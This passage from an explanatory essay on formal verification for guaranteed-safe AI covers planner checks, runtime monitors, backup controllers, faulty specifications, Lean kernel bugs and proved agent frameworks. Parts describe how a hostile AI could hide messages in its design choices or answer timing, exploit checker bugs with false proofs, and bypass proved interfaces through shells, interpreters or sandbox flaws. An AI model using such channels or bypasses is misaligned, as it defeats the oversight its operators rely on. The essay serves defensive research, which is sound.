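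*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the planner's feedback points to a missing condition and the model makes the smallest edit that allows a plan to exist. This is efficient, but the smallest edit may be wrong. For example, deleting the rule that the boiler needs the pump would also have made the assistant's first schedule pass.

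Some measures of success would not detect this. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) mainly counts how often the planner reaches the goal using the language model's files, but a planner can do that even with files that describe the problem incorrectly. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization* also compares the facts in the language model's file with those in a reference version, but in ordinary use no reference version exists. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better, but a planner can't identify the incorrect translations.

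In their work on robot arms and other programs, Wu and colleagues sensibly tested each set of formal rules before relying on it. The set had to accept three safe programs and reject three unsafe ones, all written without reference to the rules. They also read a random fifth of the rules themselves, then froze the rules so that an agent struggling with a proof could not weaken them. For the heating system, a test plan that starts the boiler with the pump off would expose the missing rule.

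### What checking adds

How much a check improves plans depends on how good the plans already were. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans for 71 instructions from five small language models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. On average, the models left out 10 or 11 necessary actions per plan, including safety checks and preparatory steps. A validator with a complete set of preconditions would reject most such plans, but someone would first have to write down the preconditions the models overlooked.

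Larger models make fewer planning errors for checking to correct. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a vision-language model planned tasks for a robot arm, and its plans were correct in 93% of episodes without checking. Checking and replanning raised this to 100%, while the competing methods carried out an incorrect plan in 5% to 7% of episodes.

But this checker is a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's actions will do, so the 100% is a test result and not a proof. With a different learned world model, the checker failed to approve 38% of the plans within the allowed number of attempts, and the robot carried them out anyway. Those plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved ones, so that checker's approval was almost useless for predicting success. Some of the failures came from execution, since a robot can follow a correct plan and still fumble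 an object.

*GARV* (2026) is closer to a formal guarantee. It addresses the gap between a plan's actions and what the robot physically does. For example, "Go to the store room" may allow several routes, one of which crosses a forbidden area. Given a map in the form of a graph, a description of what each action permits, and a safety rule, *GARV* checks every permitted route. It returns either a certificate, valid relative to these inputs, or a route that breaks the rule. If the operator can control which route the robot takes, it also searches for the most efficient safe choice that leaves the plan's actions unchanged. The plan is nondeterministic in the same way as the thermostat, with routes in place of switching points. Office work has the same gap, because an agent could carry out "share the accounts with the auditor" by e-mail or by making a folder public.

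### Errors over long runs

The repaired heating schedule has only four actions. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula $(1-\epsilon)^n$ matters more for longer plans, because small errors in the world model add up. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. If the error rate is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9% after 1,000 steps and 99% after 10,000.

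The smaller number is hard to justify because, as with failure rates on prompts, it takes about three million independent observations without an error. An engineer might collect that many for a motor, but probably not for a type of business negotiation.

The formula also assumes that $\epsilon$ is the error rate at each step when no earlier step has gone wrong. If $\epsilon$ is only each step's overall error rate, regardless of what happened earlier, the guarantee can be much weaker. The general lower bound on the probability of an error-free run is then $1-n\epsilon$, which is zero for 1,000 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand. In that case, every run might contain exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step.

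For many physical models, the actual risk is probably lower than either bound. If someone has underestimated how fast the office loses heat, the estimate is wrong at every hour of the night, so the twelve hours share one mistake instead of each adding a separate chance of one. A long run is then hardly riskier than a short one, but the same mistake will recur the next night.

### Rechecking and monitoring

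Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This helps because each new check can start from a fresh measurement. Dividing a run into shorter pieces does not by itself improve the overall guarantee, since ten blocks of 100 steps, each with a 90.5% guarantee, still come to 37% together.

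Suppose the office really loses heat at $k = 0.12$, above the model's limit of 0.1. Under the approved schedule, the office falls to 4.2 degrees by 04:00 and the pipes are at risk. Now suppose software reads the thermometer every hour and leaves the boiler off only if the same faulty model predicts at least 5 degrees an hour later. At 03:00 the thermometer reads 5.4 and the prediction for 04:00 is 4.4, so the software starts the pump and boiler. The office never drops below 5 degrees, because the error in $k$ matters much less over one hour than over eight.

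The readings can also show that the model is wrong. According to the model, the office can't be colder than 14.6 degrees at 22:00, but it is at 13.9. A runtime monitor, which compares predictions with observations while the system operates, could raise the alarm six hours before the boiler is due to start. (The thermometer might be at fault instead, but the owner would want to know that too.)

Even a system with a real guarantee needs a monitor, because the proof shows only that the schedule is safe if the model is sound, and the monitor tests whether it is. Wu and colleagues build similar tests into their verified programs to check assumptions about each program's surroundings as it runs.

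When the alarm goes off, shutting down may not be enough. For older robots, shutting down at preset limits often was enough because designers could anticipate most risks, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*. NVIDIA, which sells a safety platform for robots, likewise argues that methods designed for structured environments fail once robots leave their cages. Some systems also can't simply stop, such as a self-driving car, which Dalrymple and colleagues say needs a trustworthy backup system to bring it to a safe state.

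### Backup controllers

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic design for such a backup, the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller that is not fully verified runs the system, while a monitor checks whether the system is about to breach a safety limit. If so, a simpler, verified controller takes over. In a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

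Proving that the backup works in every situation can be very hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) Their design always keeps one checked escape plan in storage. At each step:

1. The advanced controller, which could be a neural network, proposes a command.
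2. A second unverified controller adds further commands that are meant to bring the system to safety afterwards.
3. A decision module checks the whole sequence against the world model, under every disturbance that the model allows.
4. If the sequence is safe forever, the module stores it as the new escape plan and carries out its first command. Otherwise it carries out the next command of the old escape plan.

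"Safe forever" means the system can finish the sequence and then repeat the last command indefinitely. For a car, the sequence might be to steer to the side of the road and stop.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a safe escape plan and the decision module is correct. The proof is by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, the rest of it is still safe after each step, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. If a check takes too long, the module stops checking and uses the stored plan.

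A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem shows that the advanced controller keeps full control if all its commands leave a way back to safety and the other two components are as good as possible. In a simulation with groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks caused a collision when used alone. With the black-box design, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

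For the heating system, the escape plan is to start the pump and boiler and let the thermostat control them. The software only has to check that this plan would still work after one more hour without heating, so it never has to approve a whole night's schedule.

Checking at every step takes computing time. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) does most of the checking in advance by certifying a region of inputs where the robot's control module always behaves safely. While the robot runs, a "shield" replaces unsafe actions with certified safe ones only outside that region.

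These designs shorten what a verifier has to predict, but they still need the world model. Mehmood and colleagues assume that the model is accurate, and point out that conventional control theory does too. The per-step error rate therefore still applies, though a simple escape plan may make it much easier to keep low.

### Office and research agents

Robots and aircraft obey fairly well-known equations of motion and often have somewhere safe to stop. An agent that works through software tools has one advantage over them because other software can read much of its surroundings exactly. The accounts assistant's verifier can fetch the current ledger before every payment, so the practice of planning over short horizons and repeating the checks carries over well from robots and aircraft.

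But a check that looks only a short way ahead can miss a later failure. Suppose the firm has £20,000 in the bank and must pay £15,000 in wages on Friday, with no income expected before then. The agent pays one supplier £4,000 on Monday and another £4,000 on Tuesday. Neither payment overdraws the account, but the second leaves £12,000, which is too little to pay the staff. The verifier therefore has to check, as in black-box simplex, whether a safe way to finish still exists after each action. Monday's payment passes this check because it leaves £16,000, and Tuesday's fails.

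It is often impossible to check a full plan in advance for agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. A research agent can't list the papers it will read before it has searched for them. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check plans before execution, and most of those methods need a fixed workflow. Monitoring during the run works better for agents that improvise. It reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but the guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches.

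Blocking bad actions also doesn't produce good plans. In a study of agents handling transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very weak. The result is still plausible, because a filter that only blocks actions leaves the agent to improvise again, whereas the black-box design always has a checked alternative ready.

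Monitoring works well for an agent's records and poorly for its effects on people. A bounced payment immediately shows up as a mismatch between the ledger and the bank's records, but a firm may not find out that a letter upset a customer until weeks later, if at all.

Backup controllers are the hardest of the three to transfer. Some agents, such as a research agent that only reads papers and takes notes, can stop at any point. For others, engineers can create a safe state. A database can undo an unfinished group of changes, and a mail system can hold messages as drafts. If the bank accepts the payroll as a single file that it processes completely or not at all, an interruption can't leave half the staff unpaid.

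An escape plan cannot undo the effect of an e-mail the customer has already read or make a leaked password secret again, so checking such actions is useful only before they happen. Stopping can also do harm, for instance an hour before a tax deadline or halfway through moving the firm's records to a new system.

The obvious fallback is to hand the task to a person. Mehmood and colleagues suggest something similar for fast aircraft, which can fly in separate circles until a human steps in. An accounts agent could hold all payments and leave the owner a note, but that is safe only if nothing falls due before the owner reads it. To check this, the verifier would need a list of deadlines and a reliable upper limit on the owner's response time.

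## How a proved result can still be wrong or unsafe

A program or plan can pass its check and still do harm, because a proof shows only that a formal statement follows from certain definitions and assumptions. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, points out that such a proof doesn't establish whether the checking software works or whether the formal statement means what people intended. For programs, the version in the proof must also match the one that runs. A correct program may also carry information that nobody asked for.

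### Specifications that miss the meaning

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers $a$, and the model specifies only that the output $r$ must be in ascending order:

$$r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_m .$$

An empty list satisfies this, since it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A program that discards its input and returns nothing therefore has a valid proof. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules that out, but the program can then return a list of zeros. Requiring both lists to contain the same values rules out the zeros, but still lets the program turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. The specification is right only once it also requires every number $v$ to occur equally often in both lists:

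$$\#_v(r)=\#_v(a)\quad\text{for every }v .$$

The checker cannot flag the faulty specifications, because each is a legitimate mathematical statement, but testing them on examples can expose the faults. *VerusEval* (2026) tests specifications that language models wrote for Verus. A good specification accepts correct pairs of inputs and outputs, and rejects wrong outputs and invalid inputs. Rejecting a wrong output doesn't count if the specification does it by excluding a valid input. For the sorting program, pairing the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output exposes the missing requirement. But only a test with repeated numbers would catch the 1, 2, 2 mistake, so passing the tests doesn't prove a specification right.

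A specification can also be empty because its assumptions can never hold, in which case any conclusion can be proved from them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested translation systems on false claims, such as that $3^{x+2}$ is 51 whenever $3^x$ is 5 (the correct value is $9 \times 5 = 45$). Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the false claim became provable. Software can look for this failure by searching for a case that satisfies all the assumptions.

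A statement that looks right may not mean what it appears to. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines addition as multiplication and then proves that $1+0=0$. Lean's standard tools accepted the proof and displayed the theorem as $1+0=0$. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 34 of the 71 Lean tasks in one project passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

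A program called a comparator can prevent such substitutions by checking the theorem against a trusted copy of the statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when Claude proved the theorem in Lean, a comparator confirmed that its statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematics library. Somebody still has to read the trusted statement and the definitions it uses, as with the Signal proofs. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need the same scrutiny. A critic of the Riemann proof objected that one such definition was trivially true, but a definition can't affect a theorem whose statement doesn't use it.

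Copying a published standard into formal language can go wrong too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that the formal specification in a cryptographic library from the firm Cryspen had computed a different function from the official standard since August 2024. The library's developers had marked the proof comparing the code with the specification as assumed, so the mismatch went undetected. This is one side of a dispute between the two firms, but this kind of error is easy to make.

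### How often translation into formal language fails

In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. In 67 cases, Lean accepted the translation as well formed, but at least one of two AI judges found it unfaithful to the original statement. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of the 67.

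One statement was that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Textbooks take for granted that all the matrices have inverses, but Lean's library assigns zero as the "inverse" of any matrix that doesn't have one. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption in the translation but does not contain the identity.

GPT-5.2 produced more well-formed translations when it could see Lean's error messages and try again, but the judges rejected a larger share of them. Without any tools, it produced 54, of which the judges rejected 9 (17%). With the error messages, it produced 203, of which they rejected 76 (37%). An agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can easily change the meaning too.

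Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review by two newer models found real errors in only four. The true number is probably somewhat higher. The review did not cover the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, and it had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human judgements. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen the statements in training. Still, the high error rates from earlier in 2026 are probably out of date for textbook mathematics.

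Results for program specifications are more mixed. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), test cases contradicted 191 (36%) of the 527 well-formed specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had written for programming-contest problems. The same model, acting as a judge, approved 49 of those 191. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems in another benchmark, but only 81.3% passed a stricter comparison with the benchmark's own specifications.

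Translation is least reliable when the original contains a mistake, which is when a check matters most. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated steps from students' proofs, and experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Many of the failures silently corrected the student's error. Cornish and colleagues tested for this problem on 12,784 correct reasoning steps, each paired with a version altered to make it wrong. All four specialised translation models often turned the wrong version into a provable statement, and those best at translating correct steps tended to do this most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less.

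Faulty code causes a similar problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models wrote well-formed specifications consistent with the requirements for only about a quarter of incorrect programs. Specifications that would have allowed the bug were less common, and more of them copied the program's mistake than were too weak. A model should therefore write the specification from the owner's request before it or anyone else writes the code.

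Having an AI review its own specification isn't enough. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise statistical theory in Lean in which three false statements survived several rounds of AI self-review until a human constructed counterexamples. The agent had repeatedly failed to prove them and had proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of the proofs. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and that they recheck it if proof attempts keep failing.

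### Proofs about a different program

Suppose the invoice script has the right specification, and its proof shows that it changes only the results file. The proof uses a model of the file system in which every name refers to a separate file. But on the office computer, the name of the results file is a link to the payroll file, so the script overwrites the payroll file when it writes to the permitted name.

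Tolmach and Klaus warn about this gap between code and its formal version in their analysis of AI-written proofs. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. The fixes are useful even if the formal version was inaccurate, because programmers can confirm each bug in the real code. But if Claude overlooked an error path in the code, a proof about the formal version doesn't cover that path.

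Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies on several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, stored votes in a set, so a server's old vote remained after it voted again, whereas the real code replaces the old vote.

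The benchmark behind these examples, *SysMoBench* (2025), found that leading language models described small components well but struggled with large systems such as an implementation of Raft. Those results are now old, and newer language models may understand such systems much better, but a proof checker would not show whether they do. *Algebraic World Model* (2026), which proves properties of formal models of games, planted errors to test what checking would catch. A procedure combining Lean with an audit of the theorem statements caught all 12 invalid proofs. It also flagged all six theorems that held only because their assumptions were impossible or they covered no starting positions, but it caught none of the errors planted in the rules of the formal models.

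Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code with conventional software that follows a precise definition of the programming language. Engineers can then prove the translator correct, as they did for CompCert, a C compiler. Fixing one faulty rule in such a translator corrects every program that used it, whereas a language model's mistakes need fixing one at a time. An easier check is to run the formal model and the real program on the same large set of generated inputs and compare the results. This can't prove that the two agree, but it would probably expose a mistake like the one about ZooKeeper's votes.

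A deliberately simplified model can also support a guarantee if somebody shows that it allows everything relevant that the real program can do. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and the thermostat's model is an example. The file-system model wasn't one because it left out links. The firm could add links to the model, or configure the computer so that the script's folder can't contain any.

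### Faults in the checker

The proof checker is part of the trusted base, and it can have bugs like any other program. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines as one that lets someone prove a false statement. Usually this means deriving a contradiction, from which every other statement follows, so a checker with one such bug could accept a proof that any program is safe.

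Several bugs in Lean became public in 2026. In July, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. It exploited another bug in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of a formal report. This bug could defeat the recommended procedure. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, according to Lean (2026).

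By September, Lean's developers had fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models. Lean (2026) describes two of them as faults in the kernel, and nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of these. The third was in the software that runs Lean, where a counter could overflow and corrupt memory. Checkers that don't use that software were unaffected.

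Another false proof used an option in Lean that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an operation that extracts part of a text. For an enormous starting position, Lean's mathematical definition of the operation gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, and so a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler, so a firm that accepts only Lean's standard assumptions would have rejected it.

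*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports an earlier fault, in versions of Lean before 4.20.0, that did not involve a false proof. One proof-search command could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the ordinary way.

The kernel faults from 2026 needed specially constructed inputs, so they hardly matter to mathematicians checking their own work. They matter more for guaranteed-safe AI, which is supposed to work even if the author of the proof is hostile. More capable models are better at finding such faults, so the checker needs to improve along with them. Defenders can also use these models to find faults, and so far researchers have reported the faults and Lean's developers have fixed them quickly.

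Using several independent checkers helps, but a hostile model can look for a false proof that fools more than one, as Kumar's did. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million, but that rate applies only to false proofs submitted at random. A careful deployer would therefore also keep the checkers up to date, run them separately from the model's code, and recheck old proofs after every fix.

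The logic behind the checker is a smaller worry than the software. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) considers statements that a program never breaks a rule, whatever its input and however long it runs. If such a statement were false, some input would lead to a violation after a finite number of steps, and a finite calculation could show this. A logical system that could prove the false statement could therefore also prove its opposite. So a logic that contains no contradiction cannot prove a false safety statement of this form.

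### Information beyond the artifact's purpose

When many programs satisfy a specification, the AI's choice among them can carry a message to whoever reads the program. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, has acknowledged that a malicious system might hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of its designs. A proof that the design meets its specification doesn't rule this out.

The size of such a message has a limit. If the AI chooses option $i$ with probability $p_i$, the information in its choice, or entropy, averages

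$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

bits. For $N$ options, this is at most $\log_2 N$. A specification that 1,024 equally valid programs satisfy therefore allows up to 10 bits, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. That isn't much, but a thousand such programs could together carry 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of ordinary text.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have suggested requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Where uniqueness is impractical, they suggest capping the entropy of the choice. The verifier should base this cap on the number of options, because nobody can be sure what probabilities a hostile system assigns to them. A cap of three bits would allow up to eight options, including declining.

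It is easy to allow only one valid office heating schedule. Suppose the boiler must start at midnight or later, at a multiple of five minutes past the hour, and the pump always starts five minutes before the boiler. In the earlier model, any boiler start up to 04:10 keeps the pipes safe and warms the office in time, but 04:15 is too late. That leaves 51 valid schedules, or about 5.7 bits of choice. If the owner asks for the latest valid start, only 04:10 remains. The verifier can confirm this by checking each possible start time, and the firm saves fuel.

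Many calculations also have a single answer, such as the total of a set of invoices, a list of numbers in ascending order, or the tax due under fully formal rules. But many programs can calculate the same total, with different variable names, comments and orders of steps. Conventional software could remove the comments and standardise the names. If this reduced 1,024 versions to four, the choice among them would carry at most two bits. The firm could also let only a computer read the program and show the owner only the total. Requiring the shortest possible program would narrow the choice further, but proving that no shorter program works is usually impractical.

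Tasks such as designing a building, writing a marketing plan or drafting a letter don't naturally have a unique solution. The owner could force one by specifying every detail, but that would mean doing most of the work themselves. A strict template takes less effort but rules out good ideas its author did not foresee. Joe Collman, who has criticised the proposal, argues that an AI can't both help in ways people hadn't considered and be guaranteed not to produce harmful output.

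Even one bit of output can matter, because a hostile AI could answer only the requests that suit its aims, and people might not be able to tell whether it was unwilling or unable to answer the rest. The timing of an answer could carry further information, unless software releases all answers on a fixed schedule.

Dalrymple has suggested a less strict defence: training the AI with a penalty for complicated solutions and for strongly favouring some solutions over others that are equally complicated. This would discourage the AI from adding irrelevant details or choosing details to convey a message. But it would only make such behaviour less likely, and there would be no proof that it won't occur. Collman also objects that leaving information out can mislead people, and that penalising complexity may discourage helpful behaviour too. For example, a maintenance plan for the boiler becomes simpler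 if it omits a warning about a worn valve. The specification could require the warning, but only if its author already knew that the valve might be worn.

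## Proving the software between a model and its tools

An agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one often has no finished plan or program to check in advance. A developer can instead prove properties of the agent framework, the software that carries out the model's requests, without proving anything about the model itself.

Moon and Varshney call this approach containment verification. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever caused the failure. Similarly, a proved framework should block forbidden actions whether the model is badly trained, has obeyed a malicious e-mail, or has been hiding hostile aims.

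### Typed actions and a boundary policy

The developer first defines a fixed list of actions that the framework can carry out, with a type for each argument. Suppose the accounts assistant has two actions, reading an invoice and paying a positive amount $x$ to a payee $p$. The model cannot do anything else through the framework, because the framework has no code for it.

The verifier then treats the model as something that could request any action. Moon and Varshney use Dafny, where they represent the model as a procedure with no body that returns some value of the action type. The proof can't rely on which value is returned, so it has to work for every possible sequence of requests. It therefore still holds if the model is retrained or replaced with a cleverer one.

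When the framework handles a request, it moves from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$. The request is an action $a$, and the boundary event $e$ is what the framework does to the outside world in response, which may be nothing. The policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ is true exactly when the combination of these four is acceptable.

Suppose the firm allows payments only to a list $L$ of suppliers, up to £5,000 a day. Let $T$ be the total paid so far today in state $s$, and $T'$ the total in state $s'$. The policy accepts a payment if

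$$a=e=\text{pay}(p,x),\qquad p\in L,\qquad T'=T+x\le 5000.$$

It also accepts reading an invoice or refusing a request, provided that $T'=T$.

The policy has to include the event because a faulty framework could record a refusal and send the money anyway. The types also matter, because if $x$ could be negative, the model could request a payment of −£3,000, which would lower the recorded total and let it spend another £3,000.

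### From the specification to the code

A real framework stores much more than a running total, so Moon and Varshney divide the proof in two. One part is about an abstract specification, a small idealised machine $M$. For the firm, $M$ stores only $T$ and refuses any payment the policy forbids. It obeys the policy because $T$ starts at zero and no step can take it above 5,000.

The other part is a refinement proof, which connects $M$ to a detailed model $I$ of the framework. Suppose $I$ keeps a log of payments instead of a total. A state of $M$ matches a state of $I$ if the log adds up to $T$. The proof has to establish three things:

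- The starting states match. Here the total is zero and the log is empty.
- Whenever the states match and $I$ takes a step, $M$ can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event, after which the states match again.
- If $M$'s step obeys its policy $\Pi_M$, then $I$'s step obeys its own policy $\Pi_I$.

Suppose the log contains payments of £1,800 and £1,400, so $T$ is 3,200. If the model requests a payment of £1,500, both machines make it, which brings the total to £4,700. If the model then requests a payment of £400, both reject the request because the total would be £5,100.

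Now suppose the framework logged a payment only once the bank confirmed it. After the £1,500 payment, $T$ is 4,700 but the log still adds up to 3,200. The states no longer match, so the refinement proof fails. The bug would be serious in practice because three quick requests for £1,500 could all go through before the first confirmation, bringing the day's payments to £7,700.

The soundness theorem has two premises: $M$ obeys $\Pi_M$ for every sequence of actions, and $I$ refines $M$. It concludes that in every run of $I$, whatever chose the actions,

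$$\Pi_I(s_i,a_i,e_i,s_{i+1})\quad\text{for every } i\ge 0.$$

The proof is by induction. The two machines start in matching states. If they match after $i$ steps and $I$ then handles the action $a_i$, then by the second refinement condition $M$ can take a step with the same action, after which the states match again. Repeating this builds a complete run of $M$ that uses exactly the model's requests. By the first premise, every step of that run obeys $\Pi_M$, so every step of $I$ obeys $\Pi_I$.

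The containment theorem covers every request in the action type, including those the agent will never make, so proving it does not require predicting what the agent will do. Such prediction can be impossible. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with unlimited time and memory, whether it will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. With finite limits, the question is decidable but still impractical to answer. Even if an agent remembers only the last ten digits its tools returned, a verifier that can only query the agent may need more than ten billion queries.

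### The PocketFlow experiment

Moon and Varshney tried this on PocketFlow, a minimal framework that represents an agent as a graph of steps. They proved a Dafny version of its main loop, which Dafny's compiler then translated into Python. The interface had four types of action, and the proof established three invariants, or properties that hold at every point of every run:

- Every file the agent reads is inside a chosen workspace folder.
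- Every tool it calls is on an allowlist.
- The number of steps never exceeds a set limit.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney ran this process four times, on two agents under two conditions. One agent read files, and the other looked up documents before answering questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

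Those costs are low for a proof about software that may handle millions of requests, but the interface was also small. Commercial frameworks may have dozens of actions and more complicated control logic, and Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method scales to them.

The invariants are also weaker than they sound. The tool rule checks only whether a tool is on the list, not what the agent asks it to do, so a payment tool on the list could pay anybody. The file rule only requires a path to begin with the workspace folder's name. If the workspace is "/invoices", the path "/invoices/../payroll/salaries.csv" passes, but most operating systems read ".." as "go up one folder" and would open the payroll file. Other software could resolve the path before the check, but the published theorem does not require this.

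### Validation gates and an empty specification

In two of the four runs, Moon and Varshney used an information barrier to keep the specification from copying the code's behavior, including its bugs. The model that wrote the safety property saw the interface and a general template but not the implementation. A later step built the formal model of the code but could not weaken the property.

Each specification and its proof then had to pass three automatic gates:

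- Dafny must be able to parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- A stripped-down proof, with its main invariant almost empty, must fail. If it succeeds, the specification demands too little.
- A proof into which a language model has inserted a plausible error must fail. If it succeeds, the specification can't tell a faithful model of the code from a faulty one.

These tests are sensible, but one useless rule passed all three. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had fields for file paths, tool calls and steps, and none for documents. With the barrier in place, the model improvised by recording each document as a tool call, so the template's rule about tools restricted documents as intended.

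Without the barrier, the model could detect that this agent made no tool calls, and it left that field unchanged. The rule then required every member of an empty list to be on the allowlist, a condition that holds whatever the agent reads. In the same way, the firm could prove that all its cheques go to approved suppliers if it paid only by bank transfer.

The gates missed this because they tested the proof's general structure but not whether each safety rule ever applied to anything. Moon and Varshney suggest adding a check that every rule covers at least one situation the agent can reach. A developer could also use the verifier to try to prove that the list of tool calls always stays empty, since a successful proof would show that the rule about tool calls restricts nothing.

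### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem covers events in a formal model. To apply it to a real agent, the developer also has to assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the proved interface and appears as an event in the formal model.

This assumption can fail in many ways. A tool might contain a line of Python that contacts the internet directly. The agent's process might have permission to write files without going through the framework. Tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search, also bypass the firm's framework. Flaws in the operating system or hardware can let a program bypass it too. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and could give a program privileges it should not have.

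They therefore recommend running the proved framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's process can do at the operating-system level. But engineers usually test sandboxes without proving them correct. Anthropic contains its own agents with sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing network traffic, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in this area.

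Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, because it already covers every request in the action type. It is less clear for effect exclusivity, since a more capable model may be better at finding a flaw in the sandbox. Even so, a hostile model can no longer get a forbidden payment through with a clever request, and has to break conventional software that engineers can inspect and repair.

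### Narrow and general interfaces

Suppose the firm adds an action that runs shell commands, which can contain any program. If the policy permits every command, the theorem still holds but establishes only that the framework ran the commands the model issued. The agent could also use the shell to get around the other rules. It could pay an unlisted supplier by running a script that contacts the bank directly, and the framework would record a shell command instead of a payment. Moon and Varshney accept that exposing a general shell leaves the guarantee no stronger than the shell itself.

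An allowlist of programs doesn't help if one of them is an interpreter, such as Python. Franco and Gershenson point out that the danger then moves from the choice of program to the data the agent gives it. The agent runs only Python, which is on the list, but the script it passes to Python can do anything. They also prove that no automatic guard can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and no others.

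Like a text filter, a guard can be safe even if it blocks some harmless programs, and the simplest way to make it safe is to have it refuse whatever it can't model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a proved checkpoint for tool calls that does this. In tests with simulated attacks, 13% of the calls the checkpoint stopped used tools whose effects it could not determine, such as general shell commands. The framework could instead accept only programs that come with a proof, as in proof-carrying code, but this is slow for the dozens of small commands that a coding agent runs in an hour.

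In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) keep the shell but put a narrow interface behind it. Their system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its outgoing network requests at a proxy. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 types of abstract action, such as copying or uploading a file. The command's changes become permanent only if a formal policy permits all these actions.

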